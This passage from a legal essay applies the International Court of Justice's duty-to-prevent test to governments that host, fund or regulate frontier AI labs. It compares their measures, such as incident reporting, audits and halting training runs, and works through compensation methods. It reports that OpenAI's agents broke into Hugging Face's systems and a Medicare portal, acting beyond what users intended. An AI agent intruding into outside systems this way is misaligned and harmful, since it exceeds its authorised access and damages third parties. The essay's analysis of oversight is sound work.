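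The Commission can demand documents and information, and can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the testing raises serious concern about systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

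Unlike Lutnick's letter, these powers come from legislation written for AI models, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. But the powers protect people in the EU, so a withdrawal order would not stop a lab from serving users elsewhere. The Act also does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would therefore largely not cover an army using a model to find members of an ethnic group outside Europe.

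The EU is not a party to the Genocide Convention, but its member states are. They would have to act through their national powers, EU sanctions and diplomacy, and the Commission. A member state could not easily excuse inaction by saying it had handed the regulation of AI models to the EU.

### What state investors own

The state investors that appear most often in the labs' funding rounds are MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024; the Qatar Investment Authority; and GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign funds. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that GIC had co-led a $30 billion round, with MGX among the other lead investors and the Qatar Investment Authority also taking part. In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, named the Qatari fund and MGX as investors in a $20 billion round. OpenAI named MGX in January 2025 as one of the first equity funders of Stargate, its data-centre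 venture, and press reports have listed MGX among OpenAI's own shareholders since 2024.

These announcements do not include the amount each fund invested, but the figures for Anthropic's February round set an upper limit. The round valued the company at $380 billion, and all the investors who took part bought just under 8 per cent of it in total. GIC and MGX can each have bought only a fraction of that, although both may hold shares from other purchases. According to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic then raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which would have reduced earlier investors' percentages unless they bought more.

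The announcements also do not mention votes or board seats for any state investor, and shares in these companies often come without either. Court documents reported by the *New York Times* in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic but had no votes and no board seat. In 2024 a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX for about $500 million, and CNBC reported that the shares carried no votes.

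Even ordinary voting shares would give an investor only limited power over these companies, because a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of its directors, and a non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's commercial company. If Anthropic lists its shares as planned, its prospectus will have to name anyone holding more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares. For now, no foreign state investor is publicly known to have as much power in an American lab as the hypothetical fund described earlier, which has 15 per cent of the votes and one director.

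The prospect of further investment may give a fund more influence than the shares it already has. In a memo to staff published by *Wired* in July 2025, Amodei wrote that taking Gulf investment would have a real downside, because the implied promise of more money later could give the funders some soft power over the company. This is good evidence that such influence exists, since Amodei is the person the investors would be trying to influence. He proposed to resist it by taking the money without conditions and refusing any that investors later asked for.

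### Contracts, electricity and computing

A lab could give up a contract like Anthropic's with the Pentagon without much difficulty. That agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in 2026. In July 2025 the Pentagon also announced agreements of the same maximum size with Google and xAI, having already signed one with OpenAI.

A government's purchasing power affects a lab much more when the government uses it to restrict other companies' dealings with the lab. Lin wrote in a heading of the judgment that the government's measures threatened to "cripple" Anthropic. The worst of them was Hegseth's ban on defence contractors doing business with Anthropic, which would have covered large companies that supplied the lab or bought from it. So the size of a contract is a poor guide to a government's influence if the government can lawfully make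 its other suppliers choose between its business and the lab's. Lin held the ban unlawful, but the designation upheld in September still keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

Governments also help pay for computing. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other American state, exempts large ones from sales tax on their equipment. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Chinese local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Such schemes are hard to use against one lab because they are open to any company that qualifies. A government would have to change the conditions for everyone, for example by requiring data centres to report suspicious training runs.

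Control over a particular site gives a government more influence than a subsidy does. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt Stargate cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42, an Emirati company and founding partner of MGX, would build. Emirati law applies to any computing there. The United Arab Emirates could therefore be both a host state and a financing state for the same lab, and its power to inspect or close a data centre would probably give it more influence than its shares.

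### The 2007 factors applied to five kinds of state

The table applies the factors from the 2007 judgment to a lab whose model an army might use in a genocide. The chip-supplying state represents places such as Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or the Netherlands, where ASML makes the most advanced machines for producing them.

| State | Proximity to the lab | Links | Legal means | Likely effect |
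|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Hosts the headquarters, staff and much of the computing of most leading labs | Customer, regulator and security partner | Export controls, procurement, emergency powers, federal and state laws | Can stop an online service within hours, but cannot recall delivered copies |
| China | Hosts its own labs | Approval of services, state funds, some board seats | Licensing, security laws, export rules | Strong over its labs' services and future releases, weak over published models |
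| Gulf investor | Distant, unless it also hosts data centres | Minority stakes, prospect of future funding | Contract terms and any votes, plus territorial law over local data centres | Modest in general, greater before a funding round or at a local site |
| European Union as a market | Many users, some offices, few leading labs | Regular contact through the Commission | Information requests, testing, fines, withdrawal from the market | Strong over sales in Europe, weak over military use elsewhere |
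| Chip-supplying state | Usually distant | Indirect, through chip companies and their customers | Export licences for chips and machines | Slow, and mainly on future models |

The United States has more formal power over its labs than Yugoslavia had over the Bosnian Serb army, which was not subject to Yugoslav law. But if an army used a lab's model to commit genocide, the US government would have influence over the army's supplier, not the army itself. That difference would matter less if the army depended on an online model, because the lab could cut off access.

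China is in a similar position with its own labs, and its presence on some company boards resembles Belgrade's personal links with the Bosnian Serb leaders more closely than anything in the American system does. China's main weakness is the number of Chinese models already in circulation, which it can no more control than Belgrade could control the ammunition the Bosnian Serbs had inherited.

A Gulf fund with a small stake in a lab has much less influence over it than Serbia had over the Bosnian Serb army. Serbia paid many of the army's officers and supplied much of its ammunition, whereas the fund is one of many investors in a company that can raise money elsewhere. A government that runs the data centre where an army's requests are processed is closer to Serbia's position, since it could interrupt the army's access itself.

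Nothing in Serbia's case resembles the EU's influence as a market. The closest equivalent would be a large trading partner of Republika Srpska threatening to stop buying its goods. Such a threat would have put pressure on Republika Srpska over a long war, but it would have worked too slowly to matter in the week of the Srebrenica killings.

A state that supplies chips resembles Serbia in that the recipient needs its supplies, but cutting them off takes longer to have an effect. An army short of shells feels an embargo quickly, while a lab can run an existing model for years on chips it already has. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019, and Chinese labs have continued to release strong models.

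### Resistance, relocation and replacement

A lab that objects to a government's demands might move to another country. Manus, a company founded in China that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese commerce ministry still said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese export and investment rules. A frontier lab would find moving harder than Manus did, because it needs thousands of specialised staff and very large data centres, and American controls on chips and technology could still apply to it abroad.

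But governments compete for labs. After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, other countries had reason to offer it a friendlier home. A host state that often used its powers over its labs would give them a reason to spread their staff and computing across several countries. If they did, the state would gradually lose the influence on which its duty to prevent depends.

Replacement also weakens governments' influence as customers and funders. Anthropic announced its $65 billion round after the Pentagon had blacklisted it, so losing its largest possible customer did not scare investors away. On the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. If one state fund had refused to invest in Anthropic's February round because it disliked the company's safeguards, the many other investors could probably have taken its share.

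Under the 2007 judgment, a state cannot excuse inaction by arguing that another investor would take its place. A lab would also find it harder to ignore three sovereign funds that jointly demanded a safeguard before a funding round than one fund acting alone. But if a fund owns a fraction of 1 per cent of a lab, has no director on its board and does not plan to invest again, it is hard to name a measure that could contribute to prevention, beyond asking questions and telling the host state what it learns.

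## What a government would have to know and do

Under the 2007 test, a state with influence over a lab would be in breach only if it also knew, or should have known, of a serious risk and manifestly failed to use the means it had. If the test applied to frontier labs and covered grave harms other than genocide, a victim state would have to show what the government knew and what it could have done. To win compensation as well as a ruling, it would also have to show what harm the government's inaction had caused.

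### What governments have heard

Governments have had many general warnings about AI. In February 2026, more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, published the second International AI Safety Report. They wrote that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They thought that existing systems could not yet escape human control but that the relevant abilities were improving.

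Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also warned governments in person when they briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Amodei said that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons and that models might become too capable for their developers to control. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI". Bengio also spoke and called the dangers "real and imminent", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France are permanent members of the Council, so the main host states heard these warnings directly.

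By then, AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had already caused harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council about the attack at the September meeting.

Australia learned of another incident with a long delay. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the later dates from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

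- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally.
- On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. It wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email.
- On 15 September the agency confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.
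- Nine days after OpenAI sent the email, the news reached the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed the agency. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

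Australia was the victim, and in a claim against the host state the question would be when American officials knew, or should have known. OpenAI's staff are not organs of the United States, so the American government did not automatically know what they knew in August. But the Hugging Face attack gave officials a good reason to ask OpenAI whether its agents had broken into anything else. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI found the Australian breaches in a review that followed the Hugging Face attack, so it could have answered by mid-August.

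The nine-day delay in Canberra raises the question of whose knowledge counts as the state's. Services Australia is part of the state, so a claimant could argue that Australia knew on 11 September, when the agency's staff read the email, even though the country's leaders did not. A host state that received a similar email about a danger abroad could not easily excuse itself by saying that its officials were slow to pass it on.

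### General warnings and specific dangers

Governments that heard the Security Council briefing might already have a duty to act, or the duty might arise only once they learn of a particular danger. The 2007 judgment gives some support to each view.

The International Court of Justice did not require Belgrade to know exactly what would happen at Srebrenica. It said that the scale of the events could not have been foreseen with certainty but "might at least have been surmised". It also relied on the local hatred, which was a general warning sign and not evidence of a plan. AI provides another reason to accept general warnings. An army preparing a massacre has to give orders and move troops, which a neighbouring government may notice. A model that malfunctions or escapes its developer's control may give no such signs. If a government could wait for a specific warning, its duty might not begin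 until it was too late to prevent the harm.

However, the International Court of Justice dated Belgrade's knowledge only from the VRS's decision to take the Srebrenica enclave, not from the general warnings it had received earlier. More than two years before that decision, in April 1993, the Security Council adopted Resolution 819, which the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) quotes in a judgment on the Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica. The resolution demanded that all parties treat the town as a safe area, condemned ethnic cleansing, and required Yugoslavia to immediately stop supplying arms to Bosnian Serb paramilitary units. This was much more precise than anything the Council heard about AI in 2026. The Court may have discounted the resolution because it warned of expulsion rather than genocide.

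The Dutch judges also relied on concrete evidence. They applied the European Court of Human Rights' standard, which requires authorities to act if they knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the lives of identified people. By the evening of 12 July 1995, the peacekeepers' commanders had received growing reports that Bosnian Serb soldiers were using serious violence against the male refugees. A lieutenant had seen the men's identity documents piled in a garden. The next morning the commanders also knew that nine bodies had been found. The judges held that the commanders had known of a real risk to the men's lives, even though the commanders were not sure that all the men would be killed.

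Nobody at the Security Council identified a dangerous model, a group planning an attack or the likely victims. The heads of the labs also benefit when people believe their products are powerful, so a government might reasonably discount some of what they say. It would have less reason to discount what Bengio says, since he does not run a lab.

I think the best reading combines the two answers. A general warning should be enough to require a government to find out more, for instance by asking labs for their test results and making them report incidents. A specific warning, such as intelligence that a named group is using a model to make a dangerous virus, should require the government to intervene. The Court did not draw this distinction, but it fits the idea that a state should do what is reasonable in the circumstances, and it resembles van den Herik and Irving's distinction between continuing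 prevention and rescue.

A claimant would have to show that the government had been warned of the kind of harm that later occurred. Because of the incidents of 2026, a host state could no longer treat the risk of a lab's agents breaking into other people's computers as speculation after July. But the incidents did not show that an AI system was about to cause mass deaths, and OpenAI said that no personal health records had been accessed in Australia.

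Host states are also likely to learn of specific dangers before anyone else. American officials, for example, may learn of them through the labs' briefings and early access to new models. A sovereign fund with a director on a lab's board may learn a good deal, although directors usually have to keep the company's affairs confidential. A fund without votes or a director may know little more than the public. If only specific warnings give rise to the duty, a financing state will often have no duty until someone else tells it about the danger.

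### What a host state could do

For a host state, the main measures reasonably available would be compulsory incident reports, audits, licensing and an order to halt a training run.

**Incident reporting.** Reporting is the easiest of these measures to defend as reasonably available, because AI companies themselves support it. The Australian government is considering a compulsory scheme for cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the Security Council for international reporting mechanisms for serious safety incidents.

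The Medicare breach shows what such a scheme would need. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete. A scheme should therefore set a short deadline and let a company correct its first report later. Reports should go to staff responsible for reading them. The host state would also have to warn other governments, as Albania should have warned approaching ships about the mines in its waters. If the United States had received a report in mid-August and promptly told Canberra, Australia could have begun checking the portal about a month earlier.

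**Audits.** Reports depend on what a company finds and chooses to disclose, so a careful government would also want to check them. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on searching about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using its own AI models and around 7,000 specialised chips. A government could not easily repeat a search of that size, but it could appoint auditors to examine how the company searched, test a sample of the results and interview the staff responsible. The government would have better evidence of its own diligence if it, rather than the company, chose the auditors.

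A host state could require a licence before a lab trains or releases its most capable models. Parliaments usually need months or years to set up a licensing system, so whether the measure was reasonably available depends partly on how long the government had known about the danger. The Security Council first met about the risks of AI in 2023 and met again in 2024, so its permanent members cannot say that the subject was new to them in 2026.

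At the September meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions. The United States can oppose a global regulator without breaching a duty to prevent harm, because it can license its labs under national law. If it did not regulate them under national law either, a claimant could quote Kratsios's advice against it.

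**Halting a training run.** This is the most drastic of the four measures and would be reasonable only with evidence of a specific danger, for instance that the model was breaking into outside systems or that thieves were about to copy it. Developers normally save copies of a model during training, so a short halt would delay them and leave computers idle but would not destroy the work already done. A government could order a halt for a few days while its experts investigated, then let training continue if the danger proved small. It could also start by asking the developer to stop voluntarily. According to Mint, Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make its releases safe, so a government could hold the company to that promise.

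A government would also have to consider the harm its own restrictions might do. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model to respond to the July attack because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. The European standard that the Dutch judges applied allows for such problems, since it takes account of the authorities' priorities and resources and does not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on them. A government that considered halting a training run but decided to monitor it more closely instead would have a reasonable defence, even if its decision proved wrong. Serbia had no such defence, because it did not show that it had taken any steps.

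### What a financing state could do

A financing state has its best opportunity to influence a lab before it pays. It could make its investment conditional on independent testing, prompt notice of serious incidents, and permission to pass safety information to the host state and any other government at risk. If it paid in instalments, it could withhold the next one until the lab complied. The lab might refuse these terms, as Amodei planned to refuse conditions from Gulf investors. A state that asked for them would have made some effort, but if it invested after a refusal, a claimant would ask why it had given up the safeguard so easily.

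A state that owns shares can use any votes and board seats that come with them. State C's fund, in the earlier example, could propose a safety committee or oppose the reappointment of managers who had hidden incidents. Its director on the board could insist on discussing a warning, but would also have legal duties to the company and could not simply follow the government's orders.

Threatening to withdraw an investment is usually more useful than withdrawing it. If a state's fund sells its shares, the state loses its votes and its access to information. In an emergency lasting a few days, a sale would do little, but a minister could telephone the lab's chief executive and the host government the same day.

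A financing state's duty would therefore usually be much lighter than a host state's. A financing state would be most likely to be found in breach if it had learned of a specific danger through its director and told nobody.

### Why breach and compensation are separate

If a government neglected these measures and serious harm followed, a court could find a breach without awarding any money, as the Court did in Serbia's case. Paragraph 462 allows compensation only if it is sufficiently certain that the genocide would have been averted had the state met its obligations. Without this requirement, a government that could have made only a slight difference might have to pay for everything the perpetrators did. But the requirement also makes compensation all or nothing, so a state that had a real but uncertain chance of saving people pays nothing, just like a state that had almost no chance.

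The reparation orders in the Myanmar judgment do not show what a state should pay if it only failed to prevent genocide, because Myanmar's own forces committed the genocide. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the Court allowed The Gambia to claim reparation on behalf of Rohingya victims and ordered Myanmar to allow and facilitate their safe return. Myanmar must also pay compensation where it cannot fully repair the harm in other ways. According to Mail & Guardian, the judges did not fix an amount, and Myanmar has two years to report on the measures it has taken and propose compensation. The Court kept jurisdiction over reparation, according to Akin.

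### The Dutch ruling on Srebrenica

The Dutch courts had to decide what a state owes when it denied a chance of survival to people who might have died anyway. The Mothers of Srebrenica, a foundation representing victims' relatives, sued the Netherlands over the conduct of Dutchbat, the Dutch battalion of United Nations peacekeepers in the Srebrenica enclave.

The foundation relied partly on the duty to prevent genocide, but the Supreme Court of the Netherlands rejected that argument in July 2019. It held that Article I of the Genocide Convention is too general for private people to enforce directly against the state in a Dutch court. The court instead applied the Dutch law on wrongful acts, interpreting it in line with the European human rights to life and to protection from inhuman treatment. It held that the Netherlands was not responsible for Dutchbat's acts before 11 p.m. on 11 July 1995,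 because the battalion was still under United Nations command and the Dutch state did not have effective control over it.

After that time the state had effective control. On 13 July Dutch soldiers outside their compound continued to guide refugees to the buses in groups, although the commanders knew that the men were in danger. The Supreme Court held that this was not wrongful. It reasoned that the Bosnian Serbs would have continued to remove the refugees without Dutch help, and that the soldiers' presence prevented chaos in which women, children and elderly people might have been crushed.

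The Supreme Court treated the approximately 350 men inside the compound differently. It held that Dutchbat should have warned them of the danger and let them choose to stay when the other refugees left. Their prospects would still have been very poor, because the Bosnian Serbs would probably have found them and pressed the Dutch hard to hand them over. But the Bosnian Serbs might not have risked an open attack on United Nations troops, or other governments might have applied enough pressure in time.

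The Court of Appeal had estimated the men's chance of escape at 30 per cent. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands lowered this to 10 per cent, so the state was liable for 10 per cent of the damage suffered by the men's surviving relatives. It did not order the state to pay the foundation, because only the relatives could claim damages. The court confirmed in its press summary, *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case*, that the relatives could seek compensation from the state.

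The two courts applied different law. Rijnhout, in *Mothers of Srebrenica*, analyses the Dutch ruling as a question of causation and partial liability in Dutch tort law, and the ruling does not bind the International Court of Justice. The Dutch judges also had an easier question, because they had to consider one decision about 350 men in one place on one afternoon, while the International Court's judges in 2007 would have had to estimate how Mladić and the other Bosnian Serb leaders would have reacted to pressure from Belgrade.

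The Dutch ruling is more generous to victims on compensation than the 2007 judgment, but less strict about whether the state did wrong. In 2007 the Court would not excuse Serbia's inaction merely because action might have failed. The Dutch judges accepted that Dutchbat could continue helping with the evacuation outside the compound, because stopping would not have reduced the danger to the men. A government might use similar reasoning to defend its continued support for an unsafe lab, arguing that other investors would have replaced its money. But the Dutch soldiers also protected other people by staying. A government would need to show that its continued involvement brought a comparable benefit, for example by keeping safety inspectors inside the lab.

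### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that criminals use the online model of the lab in state A to shut down hospitals in state D, causing losses of $1 billion. State C's fund holds 15 per cent of the lab's votes. A week before the attack, both A and C received a specific warning about the criminals' plan, and neither did anything. Assume that both owed D a duty to prevent the attack and manifestly failed to meet it. These figures are invented to illustrate the two methods and are not estimates of real risks.

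| Situation | Chance that action would have prevented the attack | Result under the 2007 method | Result under the Dutch method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A could have ordered the lab to close the criminals' accounts | 40 per cent | Breach declared, no compensation | $400 million |
| C could have pressed the lab through its director | 5 per cent | Breach declared, no compensation | $50 million |
| A could have given an order that was almost certain to work | 95 per cent | Breach declared, probably $1 billion | About $950 million |
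| C and two other funds could have succeeded only by acting together | None for each alone, 50 per cent together | Breach declared against each, no compensation | Nothing, unless the judges consider their joint chance |

In the first row, A had a good chance of protecting the hospitals but pays nothing under the 2007 method. The criminals might have switched to another model, so D cannot show with sufficient certainty that A's order would have protected the hospitals. The Court gave no percentage for sufficient certainty, so the 95 per cent in the third row is an assumption about what might satisfy it.

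The Dutch method ties compensation more closely to influence. A pays eight times as much as C because its chance of stopping the attack was eight times as high. If a heightened duty is meant to make influential states take more care, this gives A a financial reason to take that care long before an order would be almost certain to work. It is also less harsh on C, which could have made only a small difference.

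The last row shows a weakness in the Dutch method. Judges who assess each fund alone would find that none reduced the hospitals' chances by staying silent, so none would have to pay. The judges might not even find that the funds acted wrongly. The 2007 judgment would at least allow D to obtain a declaration against each of the three states, because its test is what the states could have achieved together. To award money as well, a court would have to combine that test with the Dutch percentages and then divide $500 million among the funds' states.

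The percentages would also be hard to establish. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court considered the same facts about the men in the compound, and one put their chance three times as high as the other did. If judges disagreed by that much about A, its bill could be $100 million or $300 million. They would also have less evidence than the Dutch judges, who knew how the Bosnian Serbs had treated peacekeepers and refugees up to then. Judges in D's case would have to guess how quickly the criminals could have found another model and whether it would have worked as well.

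A could also ask for a reduction if D had been careless. Article 39 of the International Law Commission's text on state responsibility allows a court to consider whether the injured state's negligence contributed to the damage. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. If D had ignored warnings that its hospital systems were easy to break into, A would probably make the same point.
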